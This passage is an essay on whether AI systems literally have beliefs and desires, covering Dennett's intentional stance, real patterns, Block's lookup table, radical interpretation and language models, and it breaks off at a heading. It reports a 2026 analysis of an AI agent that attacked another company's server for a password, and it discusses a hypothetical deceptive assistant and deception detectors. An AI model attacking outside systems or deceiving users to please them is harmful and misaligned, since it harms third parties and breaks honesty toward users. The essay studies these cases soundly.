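# When is it true that an AI system believes or wants something?

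## What it means to say that a machine believes or wants something

People most often explain what somebody did by citing beliefs and desires. For example, Jay skipped the party because Jay believed Sally would be there and wanted to avoid her. People now explain AI systems in the same way, often successfully. They say that a chess program attacks because it wants the queen, or that a chatbot apologises because it thinks it made a mistake. Whether such explanations are ever literally true, or are only a convenient way of talking, depends partly on how the systems work and partly on what beliefs and desires are, which philosophers were debating long before AI systems existed.

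An AI assistant with access to a user's computer writes that the budget file is in a folder named Reports, then searches that folder. When the user replies that a colleague has moved the file, the assistant stops searching. It is natural to say that the assistant believed the file was in Reports, wanted to find it, and then changed its mind.

Such questions about machines go back at least to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), which replaced "Can machines think?" with a question about an imitation game. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) argued that people can predict a chess computer's moves by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, extended such ascriptions to thermostats. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains and Programs*, denied that running a program could ever be enough to make a system's states about anything.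 In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn challenged the connectionists, who modelled the mind with neural networks, to explain how thoughts combine. Language models, of which GPT-3 (2020) was the first to become widely known, revived all of these disputes, as Millière and Buckner (2026) recount in *The Philosophy of Language Models*.

### Aboutness, attitudes and vehicles

Philosophers use the word *intentionality* to mean being about something. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, give the example of a belief about icebergs, which are not themselves about anything. A person can believe things about a file that somebody deleted last week, though they could not stand next to it. The way the object is described also matters. If I hope that Jones will marry my sister, and Jones happens to be the Mad Strangler, it does not follow that I hope the Mad Strangler will marry her.

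Intentionality is easy to confuse with doing things on purpose, but an intention in the everyday sense is only one of the states that have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* also includes beliefs, hopes, judgments, love and hatred. Dennett's 1971 paper capitalized the term to distinguish the two meanings. So saying that some state of the assistant is about a folder is a much weaker claim than saying that the assistant meant to do anything.

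A *propositional attitude* is a mental state, such as a belief or desire, directed at something that can be true or false. In "Ava believes that Lionel Jospin is a Socialist", the verb names the attitude and the clause after "that" gives its *content*. The content is what a belief represents as true or what would satisfy a desire. Ava could have a different attitude, such as hope or fear, with the same content.

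Content needs a physical carrier, which philosophers call the *vehicle*. In *Mental Representation*, Martínez (2025) mentions neurons and patterns of neural activity among the candidates. In an artificial network, the obvious candidate is a pattern of activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes an input. Martínez also sets out conditions on any theory of content. One that matters throughout this subject is that the theory must allow for *misrepresentation*, which occurs when a state represents the world as being a way it is not. The assistant's state represented the file as being in Reports, but the file was not there. A theory on which that state simply meant whatever had caused it could not count this as an error.

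Consciousness is defined separately from belief and desire. A state is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be in it, as with pain or seeing red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* (2002) introduces consciousness and intentionality independently before discussing how they relate. People mostly hold ordinary beliefs without thinking about them, and the same can be true of desires. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, someone may want for months to propose to a partner without constantly thinking about it. Some philosophers, including Searle, nevertheless hold that a mental state must at least be capable of becoming conscious. That is a substantive theory, which the definitions neither include nor rule out.

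### Belief, desire and direction of fit

A belief and a desire can have the same content but differ in how they relate to the world. The usual illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the purchases don't match the list, the man has made a mistake in his shopping, but if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the record in that they should fit the world and are false if they don't. Desires are like the list. They have the opposite *direction of fit*, because the world has to change for them to be satisfied.

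If an assistant believes that the budget file is in Reports, it should drop that belief on learning that the file is elsewhere. If it instead wants the file to be in Reports because the user asked for that, the same news should leave the desire unchanged and lead it to try to move the file. *Direction of Fit*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a robot in which one number determined whether a prior expectation of a handshake acted more like a desire or a belief. When the number was low, the expectation held firm and the robot gripped forcefully. When it was high, the expectation gave way to the other person's movements and the grip was weak.

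This contrast is hard to turn into a definition. The philosopher Michael Smith proposed, roughly, that a belief that p tends to disappear when the subject has a perception with the content that not p, whereas a desire that p tends to last and to dispose the subject to bring p about. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, object that beliefs give way only to perceptions the subject accepts. An experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road still believes that the road is dry. But accepting a perception already involves believing something, so adding this condition makes the definition circular. Some desires don't fit the definition either, since a fair-weather fan stops wanting a team to win once it starts losing.

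I think the objection succeeds against the definition and leaves the contrast usable.

How the assistant acts after being told that the file has moved is still evidence about which role a state plays, but only if we also know whether the assistant took the message as true.

### How a language model produces the behaviour

The assistant runs on a language model, a neural network that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. The text arrives as *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary:

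P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "The cat sat on the", "mat" should get a good deal of the probability and "aardvark" very little.

Two sets of numbers produce this result. The *weights* are the strengths of the network's connections, and they store what the model has learned. Training sets them, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The *activations* are temporary values that the network computes, layer by layer, from one particular input. A mechanism called attention updates each token's activations with information from earlier tokens, so the activations for "it" can come to reflect which noun "it" stands for. When Goldstein and Levinstein ask in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* whether language models represent the world, they are asking about the activations.

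Training starts with next-token prediction. Developers feed the network text, often trillions of words of it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that came next. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further on examples of good replies and on feedback. People or other models rate its replies, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to give replies that earn a high rating or some other reward. The most advanced models also learn at this stage to write out a reasoning trace before they answer.

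Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference from "the developers trained it to predict tokens" to "all it does is predict tokens, so it cannot reason". The training objective explains how the network got its weights, but not what it computes with them. Finding that out takes experiments on the trained network.

A surrounding program turns the probabilities into a reply by *sampling*. It picks a token, usually one of the more probable ones, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Because the choice is partly random, the same question can get different answers on different runs. *Tool use* also works through the text. When the model produces a command in an agreed format, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text. The user's message about the moved file likewise adds tokens and leaves the weights unchanged.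 The network computes new activations from the longer text, and another search of Reports is no longer a likely continuation.

Researchers can examine the activations with a *probe*, a small classifier that they train to detect some property from them. For the assistant, they could record activations from thousands of conversations in which the file's location varies, train the probe on some of these and test it on the rest. In the best-known example, Li and colleagues trained a model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then trained probes to tell from its activations whether each of the sixty-four squares was black, white or blank. Goldstein and Levinstein give the error rate as 1.7%. Such a result shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. To test that, researchers alter the activations and see what happens to the output. In the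 Othello model, altering the activations to "flip" a square changed the predicted moves to suit the altered board.

### Four questions about the file

The claim "The assistant believes that the file is in Reports" raises four questions. Does any state of the system have content? If so, what is that content? What attitude does the system have toward it? And what does "the assistant" refer to?

Martínez treats the first two questions separately, though some theorists think one has to answer them together. Tree rings show why the first is hard. They correlate with the tree's age, and an onlooker can count them, but nothing in the tree uses them. Similarly, a researcher with a probe may be able to tell the file's location from the activations even if nothing in the system uses them. For the activations to represent the location for the system itself, it seems that something in the system must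 use them. Experiments that alter the activations matter because they can test whether it does.

If a state does have content, it might represent that the file is in Reports, that the user's documents describe it as being there, or merely that "Reports" is a likely next word. All three fit what the assistant did, but in other cases one could be true and another false. For instance, when the user is writing a story about a lost file, the likely next word has no bearing on where any real file is.

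Even if we know the content, we still don't know the assistant's attitude toward it. The assistant might believe that the file is in Reports, be trying the folder as a guess, or be going along with something the user supposed. What it wants, if anything, is just as uncertain. If it stops searching Reports and starts on another folder, a desire to find the file would explain both steps. If it stops searching altogether, it may have wanted only to do as the user asked, or wanted nothing.

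Candidates for what holds the belief or desire include the model, the single conversation, the whole system with its search tool, and the *persona*, the character with apparent traits and views that the model adopts through training or context. The choice matters because one set of weights can serve many conversations at once, and a second conversation, which has not received the correction, may go on searching Reports. If the believer is the model, it seems both to believe and not to believe that the file is in Reports. This conflict disappears if each conversation has its own beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein switch freely between discussing models and the chatbots built on them, but suggest that questions about representation primarily concern the model, while questions about dispositions to act concern the chatbot.

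### Literal, metaphorical and merely useful

An ascription of a belief or desire to a machine is *literal* if it is true in the same sense as when it is said of a person. It is *metaphorical* if the speaker is only pointing to a likeness, as when someone says that a car doesn't want to start. It is *merely useful* if people rely on it in earnest and it gives them good predictions, although the system has no such belief or desire. Among the positions that Millière and Buckner survey, sceptics regard talk of a language model's beliefs as a category error, fictionalists keep it as a pretence that makes conversation easier, and realists take it literally.

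In 1979, McCarthy made a related distinction between when it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine and when it is useful. It is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. Much of the usefulness depends on the observer. McCarthy noted that even with a complete listing of a program, simulating it might be a billion times too slow, while predicting its behavior from its beliefs might not require a computer. A faster computer would make the ascription less useful to the observer without changing the machine. An ascription can also be true but of little use. A person might believe for decades that some descendant of Hegel was born in Louisville without the belief ever affecting what that person does.

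If ascribing a belief to an AI system helps predict its behaviour, that can be evidence that the system has the belief. Suppose an assistant says that the budget file is in the Reports folder, searches there, and stops when told that the file has moved. A programmer could write a short script that prints "The file is in Reports", searches there, and halts at any message containing the word "moved". Ascribing the belief predicts the script's behaviour over those three steps as well as it predicts the assistant's. But the script fails at once if the user says that the folder is empty, or asks which folders to back up if only the budget matters. If the assistant keeps doing what a believer would do in situations that nobody prepared it for, it becomes more likely that a single state carries the file's location and guides all of this behaviour. On many theories, having such a state is a large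 part of having a belief.

If we can predict a machine's behaviour by attributing beliefs or desires to it, that makes it more likely that the machine literally has them, but does not guarantee it. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each reply in a giant table of all possible exchanges. It would pass any test of such predictions in conversation, yet few people would credit it with beliefs. Language models do not work this way, since they produce text that is not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount.

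Dennett thought in 1971 that doubts about whether a chess computer really has beliefs were misplaced. An opponent predicts the same move whether they describe the computer as having beliefs or as storing information, and his definition of an intentional system does not require the beliefs to be real. Dennett thus set aside the question of whether the computer literally has beliefs. *Interpretationism* is a bolder view that answers it, holding that to have beliefs and desires is to be well interpreted or predicted as having them. If that is right, there is very little difference between ascribing beliefs to a machine in a reliably useful way and ascribing them literally, and Block's lookup table becomes a problem for the theory.

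## The intentional stance, from thermostats to language models

In 1971 Dennett set aside the question of whether a chess computer really has beliefs. He answered it in *True Believers* (1981), arguing that a system has beliefs if people can predict its behaviour reliably, over a wide range of cases, by treating it as a rational agent, and that there is nothing more to having beliefs. He admitted that this view had won few converts. One reason is that it seems to count far too many things as believers, since even a thermostat passes the test to a small extent.

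### Three ways to predict a system

One way to predict what a thing will do is to work out what it is made of and apply the laws of physics. Dennett calls this the *physical stance*. A cook uses it to predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In principle it works for everything, but it often takes far too much work. Someone who wants to know when an alarm clock will ring can look at the time it is set for and assume that it will work as designed, without analysing its springs or chips. This is the *design stance*, which fails if the clock is broken or in conditions it wasn't designed for, such as extreme cold.

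A predictor who takes the *intentional stance* ignores the design as well. The predictor treats the system as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and then what it ought to want. The system is then expected to do whatever would further those desires if those beliefs were true. For example, the assistant looking for a budget file has received the message that the file was moved, so it ought to believe that the file is no longer in Reports. Its purpose is to help the user, so it ought to want to find the file. We can therefore predict, without inspecting its weights, that it will look elsewhere or ask where the file went.

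Dennett's main rule for filling in the details is to attribute to the system a belief in every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. False beliefs need a special explanation, which itself consists mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes there is a snake on the barstool still correctly believes that he is in a bar and that the stool is less than a yard away. Someone predicting the system's behavior starts by assuming it is perfectly rational and lowers that standard as the evidence requires.

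Dennett's example of a lectern shows why successful prediction can't be enough by itself. Suppose we say the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would then correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett rules this case out because we already knew that the lectern would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to fit, so ascribing them gave us no new predictive power.

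### Real patterns

Dennett credits Robert Nozick with an objection to that reply. Suppose that Martians could predict everything people do by calculating the motion of every particle. They would not need the intentional stance to predict us, just as an engineer does not need it to predict a thermostat. If having beliefs depends on what a predictor finds useful, we seem to have beliefs from our own point of view but not from theirs.

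Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing something objective. They could predict every finger movement a stockbroker makes in ordering 500 shares of General Motors. But they would miss a pattern in the world if they didn't see that countless other movements, by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) uses six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots, to explain what makes a pattern real. One program produced them all by printing ten black dots, then ten white, and so on across each row, which gives five black bars. It also added random noise, from very little in one picture to so much in another that the bars disappeared. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there is little noise, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer. By Dennett's definition, a pattern is real if some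 description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot record, whether or not anyone can find that description.

A short calculation shows how this depends on noise. If noise flips a fraction q of the dots at random, an efficient code for the exceptions needs about 900 × H(q) bits, where

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

With one dot in a hundred flipped, listing the exceptions takes about 73 bits, so describing the bars saves most of the 900. With one in four flipped, the list takes about 730 bits, which is still a saving. With half the dots flipped, it takes all 900, and there is no longer a pattern, even though the program started from the same bars. Martínez and a colleague later refined this criterion using conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that produces the data from given information.

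We often don't need an exact copy, so we can leave out the exceptions and accept some errors. A gambler who bets on the next dot as if the bars were perfect will lose some bets but still make money. Another gambler might find a more complicated rule that also predicts some of the noise, and so lose less often but spend more time calculating. Dennett counts both patterns as real. How much error is tolerable depends on how much harm mistakes do and how much work the simpler description saves.

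This is why Dennett denied that beliefs are fictions. He compared them to centres of gravity, which are abstract points that help to describe real forces. Other abstract points can be defined just as precisely but are useless, such as the centre of the smallest sphere containing every sock Dennett ever lost. Beliefs are like centres of gravity because they help to describe real regularities in behaviour, including causal ones. For example, a "Free Lunch" sign draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and the beliefs it gives passers-by predict the size of the crowd better than the colour of its lettering does. Astrologers also describe patterns in human affairs, but those patterns have not proved reliable enough for anyone to get rich by betting on them.

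The argument rebuts the charge that people simply make beliefs up. It does not show that each belief corresponds to a separate structure in the head, as Fodor thought, but Dennett did not think it needed to show this. It also leaves room for conflicting interpretations of the same person. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman named Ella differently. Both predict her behavior well over the long run, but only Brown expects her to kill herself. Even if she does, Jones can treat his failed prediction as noise, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted her dinner orders. Dennett concludes that there may be no deeper fact about which of them described her real beliefs. That is hard to accept about something as serious as suicide, though formal rules for choosing an interpretation might settle some such cases.

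List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, worries that Dennett's definition makes agency depend largely on the observer. He asks instead whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent. On this approach, the success of the intentional stance is evidence that a system is an agent, rather than what makes it one.

### From a thermostat to a dog

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. McCarthy ascribed three possible beliefs to it (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even one about whether the heat is on.

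As McCarthy acknowledged, we can understand a thermostat without ascribing these beliefs to it. He chose the example partly to provoke and partly because a thermostat is simple enough to show everything the ascription involves. Ascribing the beliefs still has a small benefit, because the same three describe all thermostats, even though they measure temperature by different mechanisms. It can also help with repairs. When it was too hot upstairs in McCarthy's house, the question was whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water but failed because a valve was stuck.

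Dennett doubted that the thermostat's states are about temperature at all, because the same device, attached to other sensors and switches, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. At most it believes that something is too F, where F could be almost anything. If we give it an eye that can recognise shivering people, the knowledge that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest dealer, each addition makes it harder to think of another job the same system could do, and more reasonable to say that its beliefs are about heat and the room it is in.

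Ascribing beliefs and desires to a chess program lets people make predictions they could not otherwise make. Dennett gives an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. In principle, one could build a chess-playing computer out of such cells. Predicting its next move from the rule for single cells would mean tracking a few trillion of them through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who knew the pattern was playing chess could just look for a good move. They would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly, but they would have ruled out most of the legal moves. Still, the program's world is very small. Its "rook" could stand for anything that obeys the same rules, much as the thermostat's F could.

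Insects deal with a larger world, though sometimes apparently by routine. A digger wasp drags a paralysed cricket to its burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in, and comes out again to fetch it. We could predict this by supposing that the wasp wants to check that the burrow is safe. But when the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short way during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again, about forty times in all. A wasp that remembered finding the burrow safe would have had no reason to keep checking. Fred Keijzer pointed out in 2013 that retellings usually omit Fabre's finding that some wasps gave up the routine after a few trials and dragged the cricket straight in. The story illustrates a good kind of test, in which a belief and a fixed routine would lead to different behaviour, but it doesn't show that insects lack beliefs.

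Dogs pass many such tests. In an example from Norman Malcolm, a dog chases a cat towards an oak tree. The cat swerves and climbs a nearby maple, but the dog doesn't notice and stands barking up the oak. If the dog thinks the cat is in the oak, that explains its mistake and lets us predict many other things it would do. It should run to the maple if it hears the cat there, and it might leave the oak alone if it were afraid of the cat. The same supposed belief leads to different actions when the dog's other information or desires change, whereas each of the thermostat's states leads to only one action.

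### Degrees, thresholds and the concept of error

Dennett concluded that belief comes in degrees, with "no magic moment" at which a mere thermostat becomes a system that represents the world. This would explain why it is so hard to say where belief begins, but it leaves open what the degrees measure. Within its one activity, a chess program may be more predictable than a dog, but the dog uses what it perceives for far more purposes. McCarthy also noted that cars are more complex than thermostats but harder to ascribe beliefs to, so the degrees can't simply measure complexity.

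Another answer is that belief has a threshold. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, propose that mental states have minimal conditions, which a system can meet without having everything that goes with those states in people. One such account of belief, which they take from Fodor, requires an inner state with the right content and the causal role we ordinarily expect of a belief. Part of that role is to combine with different desires to produce different actions. The thermostat fails that standard, and the dog probably meets it. The threshold can leave some cases borderline and still settle others, just as some people are clearly bald although nobody can say exactly how few hairs a person must have to be bald.

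Donald Davidson had a much stricter standard for belief. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he argued that a creature without language has no beliefs at all. One reason he gave is that nothing about such a creature seems to settle exactly what it believes. Malcolm's dog could be said to believe that the cat went up the oak, up the oldest tree in sight, or up the tree that the cat climbed last time. These may all be the same tree, but they would be different beliefs. Davidson thought that believing something is a tree requires many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water.

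Davidson's other reason is that having beliefs requires being capable of surprise. If I believe there is a coin in my pocket and find the pocket empty, I am surprised because I notice that what I believed differs from how things are. He held that such surprise requires the concept of a belief that might be false, and suggested that only creatures that interpret one another's speech acquire it.

The argument about content is weaker than it seems, because the dog's belief may just be less specific than any English sentence we use to report it. Dennett pointed out that language often makes our attitudes look more exact than they are. He imagines a customer who asks for some baked beans and a waiter who asks how many. The customer didn't want any particular number, and a dog could similarly have a belief about a tree without having a view on its age or species.

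The argument from error is harder to answer, but it fails to distinguish correcting a mistake from thinking of it as a mistake. A dog that sees the cat in the maple and runs there has corrected its error, even if it has no idea that it was ever wrong. So a state can represent the world wrongly, and change when the evidence does, without the dog thinking of it as mistaken. Davidson's condition would also deny beliefs to very young children, which is a good reason to treat it as a condition on reflecting about one's beliefs rather than on having them.

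### A machine with a stored answer for everything

Block's lookup-table machine is a more serious problem for the intentional stance. Its programmers list every sensible conversation that could fit into, say, an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines so far, and so on. Someone using the stance could predict its answers very well, yet the machine only matches text, and Block concluded that it was no more intelligent than a toaster.

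One reply is that nobody could build such a lookup table. The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length, so the table would soon be too large to fit in the universe. Dennett observed that adding ten percent more inputs to a system can multiply its complexity many times over, and that a brain must therefore use a much more compact method. So any actual system that talks like a thinker probably isn't a lookup table. But Dennett's claim was about what belief is, and a machine nobody could build can still be a counterexample to that claim.

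Another reply is that the intelligence belongs to the programmers, who had to think of all the sensible answers. That seems right, and it explains why the conversation makes sense, much as a letter makes sense because somebody wrote it. But accepting this reply means accepting Block's main point, that we can predict a system well by ascribing beliefs to it even though it has none.

The best response is to add a condition about how the system works inside. A single belief about where a file is should guide many different answers and actions. Block's machine has a separate entry for every conversation, so one could change the entry for one question about the file and leave all the others as they were. Researchers can test whether a single state accounts for many different answers in a language model by altering its activations. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to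 Language Models*, examine evidence from such interventions. The condition excludes Block's machine, but anyone who adopts it gives up the claim that being predictable is all there is to having beliefs.

### Do language models pass?

Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) was an early and influential warning against taking the intentional stance too literally. Shanahan argued that someone who asks a bare language model who first walked on the Moon is really asking which words are likely to follow that question in text like its training data. The model answers "Neil Armstrong" but cannot check its words against the world. For Shanahan, really having a belief involves being able to revise it in light of the facts.

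Shanahan distinguished the bare model from larger systems built around it. That distinction matters more now that assistants routinely search files, run programs and respond to the results. The assistant that looks in the Reports folder, finds nothing and tries another is checking something against the world, even if that world is only a file system. Shanahan's argument therefore has much less force against it than against a model that only continues text.

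At the other extreme, Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the view that ChatGPT has a full set of mental states. They call it a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", on a par with humans (quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, 2026). They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, rather than from a theory of belief or the details of the network. They argue that answering a question normally takes knowledge, that knowing something involves believing it, that acting involves having intentions, and that these connections together lead to a full set of mental states.

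Many sceptics object that language models lack something necessary for thought, such as a body or a connection between words and things. Cappelen and Dever reply to each objection either that the models have it or that thought doesn't require it, often by pointing to the variety of human abilities. They leave consciousness out of their argument.

The argument's weak point is its starting observation, that ChatGPT answers questions. A pocket calculator also answers questions in some sense, but few people think it knows arithmetic, so answering in that thin sense doesn't imply knowledge. If "answering" is meant in a richer sense that does, sceptics will deny that ChatGPT answers questions until they see evidence of knowledge. They still have to explain why a description that everyone applies so naturally would be false. But ChatGPT's answers cannot show that it has beliefs unless we already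 have some idea of how it differs from the calculator.

### "It just predicts the next token"

Many sceptics argue that a language model only predicts the next token, so we don't need beliefs to explain what it does. Earlier work by Millière and Buckner identified one mistake in this argument, which is that it confuses what a network was trained to do with how it does it. Grzankowski and colleagues ask what else the argument would need to succeed.

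We can explain a person's action by their neurons without denying that they also acted on a belief. Someone who thinks that matrix multiplication rules out beliefs in a language model therefore has to explain why neurons don't rule them out in people. Next-token prediction also covers many different tasks. To complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model has to produce the conclusion of a valid argument. It might do so by reasoning or by repeating a familiar phrase, and we can't tell which from the fact that it is predicting a token.

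Even where the explanations do compete, the sceptic still needs theirs to be the better one. "It predicts tokens" is simpler, because it involves no mental states, but it fits any output a model could produce, so we can't use it to predict what the model will do. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a character in a story will look for a toy where she left it, although somebody moved it while she was out. If the model can keep track of what characters believe, it should also cope with quite different stories about mistaken people, whereas "it predicts tokens" is compatible with either success or failure on them.

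Sceptics do better when they point to specific failures. In one riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother died. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to asking people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many say two, without noticing that it should be Noah, and nobody concludes that they cannot reason. In Dennett's terms, such errors are noise, and the amount of noise matters. A few odd mistakes leave the pattern intact, but if a model failed whenever the wording was unfamiliar, ascribing the ability to it would hardly help us predict its behaviour.

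Grzankowski and colleagues think the sceptic's explanation probably does compete when models describe pain and pleasure. Models are trained on countless such descriptions, which may fully explain why they produce them. Grzankowski and colleagues are therefore much more cautious about consciousness than about belief. For belief and desire they defend "modest inflationism", the view that people's readiness to ascribe these states is some evidence for them, though other evidence can outweigh it. This evidence is weak, because people also readily ascribed thoughts to ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s. The paper removes a bad argument against beliefs in language models. Whether the models have beliefs then depends on what experiments find inside them, and on how much a state must do to count as a belief.

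### Quasi-beliefs and an AI agent's attack

Researchers can often study a model's behaviour without settling that question. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers proposed the term *quasi-belief* for this purpose. A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour can be interpreted, on an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes that p, so even Block's lookup table has quasi-beliefs. Interpretationists offer the same condition as a theory of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term. An interpretationist and a sceptic can therefore agree that the assistant quasi-believes that the file is in Reports, and go on to discuss what it will do next.

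Some people object that the prefix "quasi-" hides important differences. It suggests something slightly less than a belief, when a model may behave exactly like a believer in one setting and bizarrely in another. Chalmers replies that a core of consistent behaviour is enough for many quasi-beliefs, even if the model has no quasi-beliefs in areas where it is inconsistent. That answers the worry about whether the term applies at all, but anyone who uses it still has to find out where the consistent behaviour ends. People may also start to use "quasi-belief" to mean "not a real belief", although Chalmers meant to leave open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs.

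In 2026 Raphaël Millière applied the intentional stance to an AI agent that had attacked outside systems. Millière argued that describing the agent's behaviour in terms of its goals and beliefs compresses it, in the sense of *Real Patterns*, and also yields counterfactuals that people can test. Suppose that an agent has issued thousands of commands against another company's server, and someone sums them up by saying that it was trying to get a password it believed was stored there. This summary is far shorter than the log. It also implies that the agent would have left the server alone if it had been given the password at the start, and would have gone after a different machine if it had read that the password was on that one.

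Investigators could rerun the agent under those conditions. If it attacked the server even when it already had the password, they would have to drop the description or change the goal they had ascribed. The ascription can therefore fail a test, unlike the lectern's beliefs, which were made up afterwards to fit its behavior. But several descriptions may pass the first few tests. An agent that wanted the password for its own sake and one that wanted only to finish its assigned task would attack the same server. To tell them apart, investigators would need a case in which the task no longer required the password.

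## Interpreting a system from scratch

We can work out what a dog believes fairly easily because we already know roughly what dogs want. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses about animals' motives in most situations, so their actions reveal their beliefs. Nobody has a comparable list for language models. In the 1960s and 1970s, philosophers considered an even harder version of this problem, in which the interpreter starts with no knowledge of a speaker's beliefs, desires or language. They asked what evidence and assumptions could determine what the speaker believes, wants and means, and whether anything would remain undetermined.

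### From translation to interpretation

W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit", then asks "Gavagai?" when other animals appear and notes when the speaker agrees. But an undetached part of a rabbit is present whenever a rabbit is, so "Lo, an undetached rabbit part" would pass all the same tests. Quine thought that only observable behaviour could fix what words mean. He therefore concluded that translators can't discover which translation is right because there is no such fact to discover.

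Davidson turned this into *radical interpretation*, in which the interpreter works out the conditions under which each of the speaker's sentences would be true. He assumed that the interpreter already knows which sentences the speaker holds true, and when. If someone holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby and not otherwise, the sentence probably means that it is raining. But what people hold true depends both on what they mean and on what they believe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives the example of someone who calls emeralds "blue". This person may mean green by "blue" and be right about emeralds, or mean blue and be wrong. Davidson thought that no fact makes one reading correct and the other wrong, so the interpreter can choose either and stick to it.

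Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, allowed the interpreter far more evidence. He supposed that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl, including his past and how he would react in situations that never arise, and must work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones, not to offer a practical method, and he assumed that two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believe. For a language model, the physical facts would include its weights, its activations, its training, and what it would output for any input.

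Lewis thought that Davidson's approach relied too heavily on language. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from all of Karl's behaviour, including speech, and then assign meanings to Karl's words. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis added that he had been wrong to consider Karl in isolation. Elliott explains in *Radical Misinterpretation* that, for Lewis, a state is a belief because of what it typically does in members of Karl's kind, so it can still be a belief in an unusual person in whom it does something else. It is not obvious what kind a language model would belong to.

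### Charity, humanity and rationality

The interpreter also needs principles for choosing between interpretations, because the physical facts alone don't show which states are beliefs. The best known is the *principle of charity*. In Quine's version, the translator interprets the speaker so that as many of their statements as possible come out true. In Davidson's, the interpreter tries to make the speaker intelligible, even if that means ascribing some false beliefs. In Lewis's, the interpreter represents Karl as "believing what he ought to believe, and desiring what he ought to desire". Lewis suggested allowing for Karl's history by assuming that he learns from experience in roughly the same way as the interpreter but may have had different evidence.

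That comes close to the *principle of humanity*, which Richard Grandy named in 1973. Under this principle, interpreters should ascribe to a speaker the attitudes they would have had themselves in the speaker's circumstances.

Lewis's *rationalization principle* concerns action. The beliefs and desires we ascribe to Karl must give him good reasons for what he does. More exactly, of all the things he could have done, the one he did should have the highest expected utility, or tie for the highest:

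EU(action) = Σ P(state) × U(action, state)

Here P is how likely Karl thinks each state of the world is, and U is how much he would value the result of the action in that state.

These principles can lead to different readings of the same false statement. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether a museum opens on Mondays. The assistant has an old leaflet that lists Monday hours, and replies that the museum is open, but it now closes on Mondays. Someone following Quine's version of charity would look for a reading that makes the reply true, perhaps that it only reports what the leaflet lists. Someone following the principle of humanity would say that the assistant has a false belief, since anyone who had only the leaflet would believe the same.

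The rationalization principle allows that reading too, if the assistant wants to inform the user. But it equally allows that the assistant believes the museum is closed and wants to please the user, because that would make the reply a good choice as well. If the assistant then spends its own limited budget on a Monday ticket, the deceptive reading becomes less plausible, because it needs a further desire to explain the purchase. When a model only converses, we have no such actions to interpret. As *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes, it is easy to catch a model contradicting itself, but not obvious which of its statements, if either, expresses its belief.

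### Trading beliefs against desires

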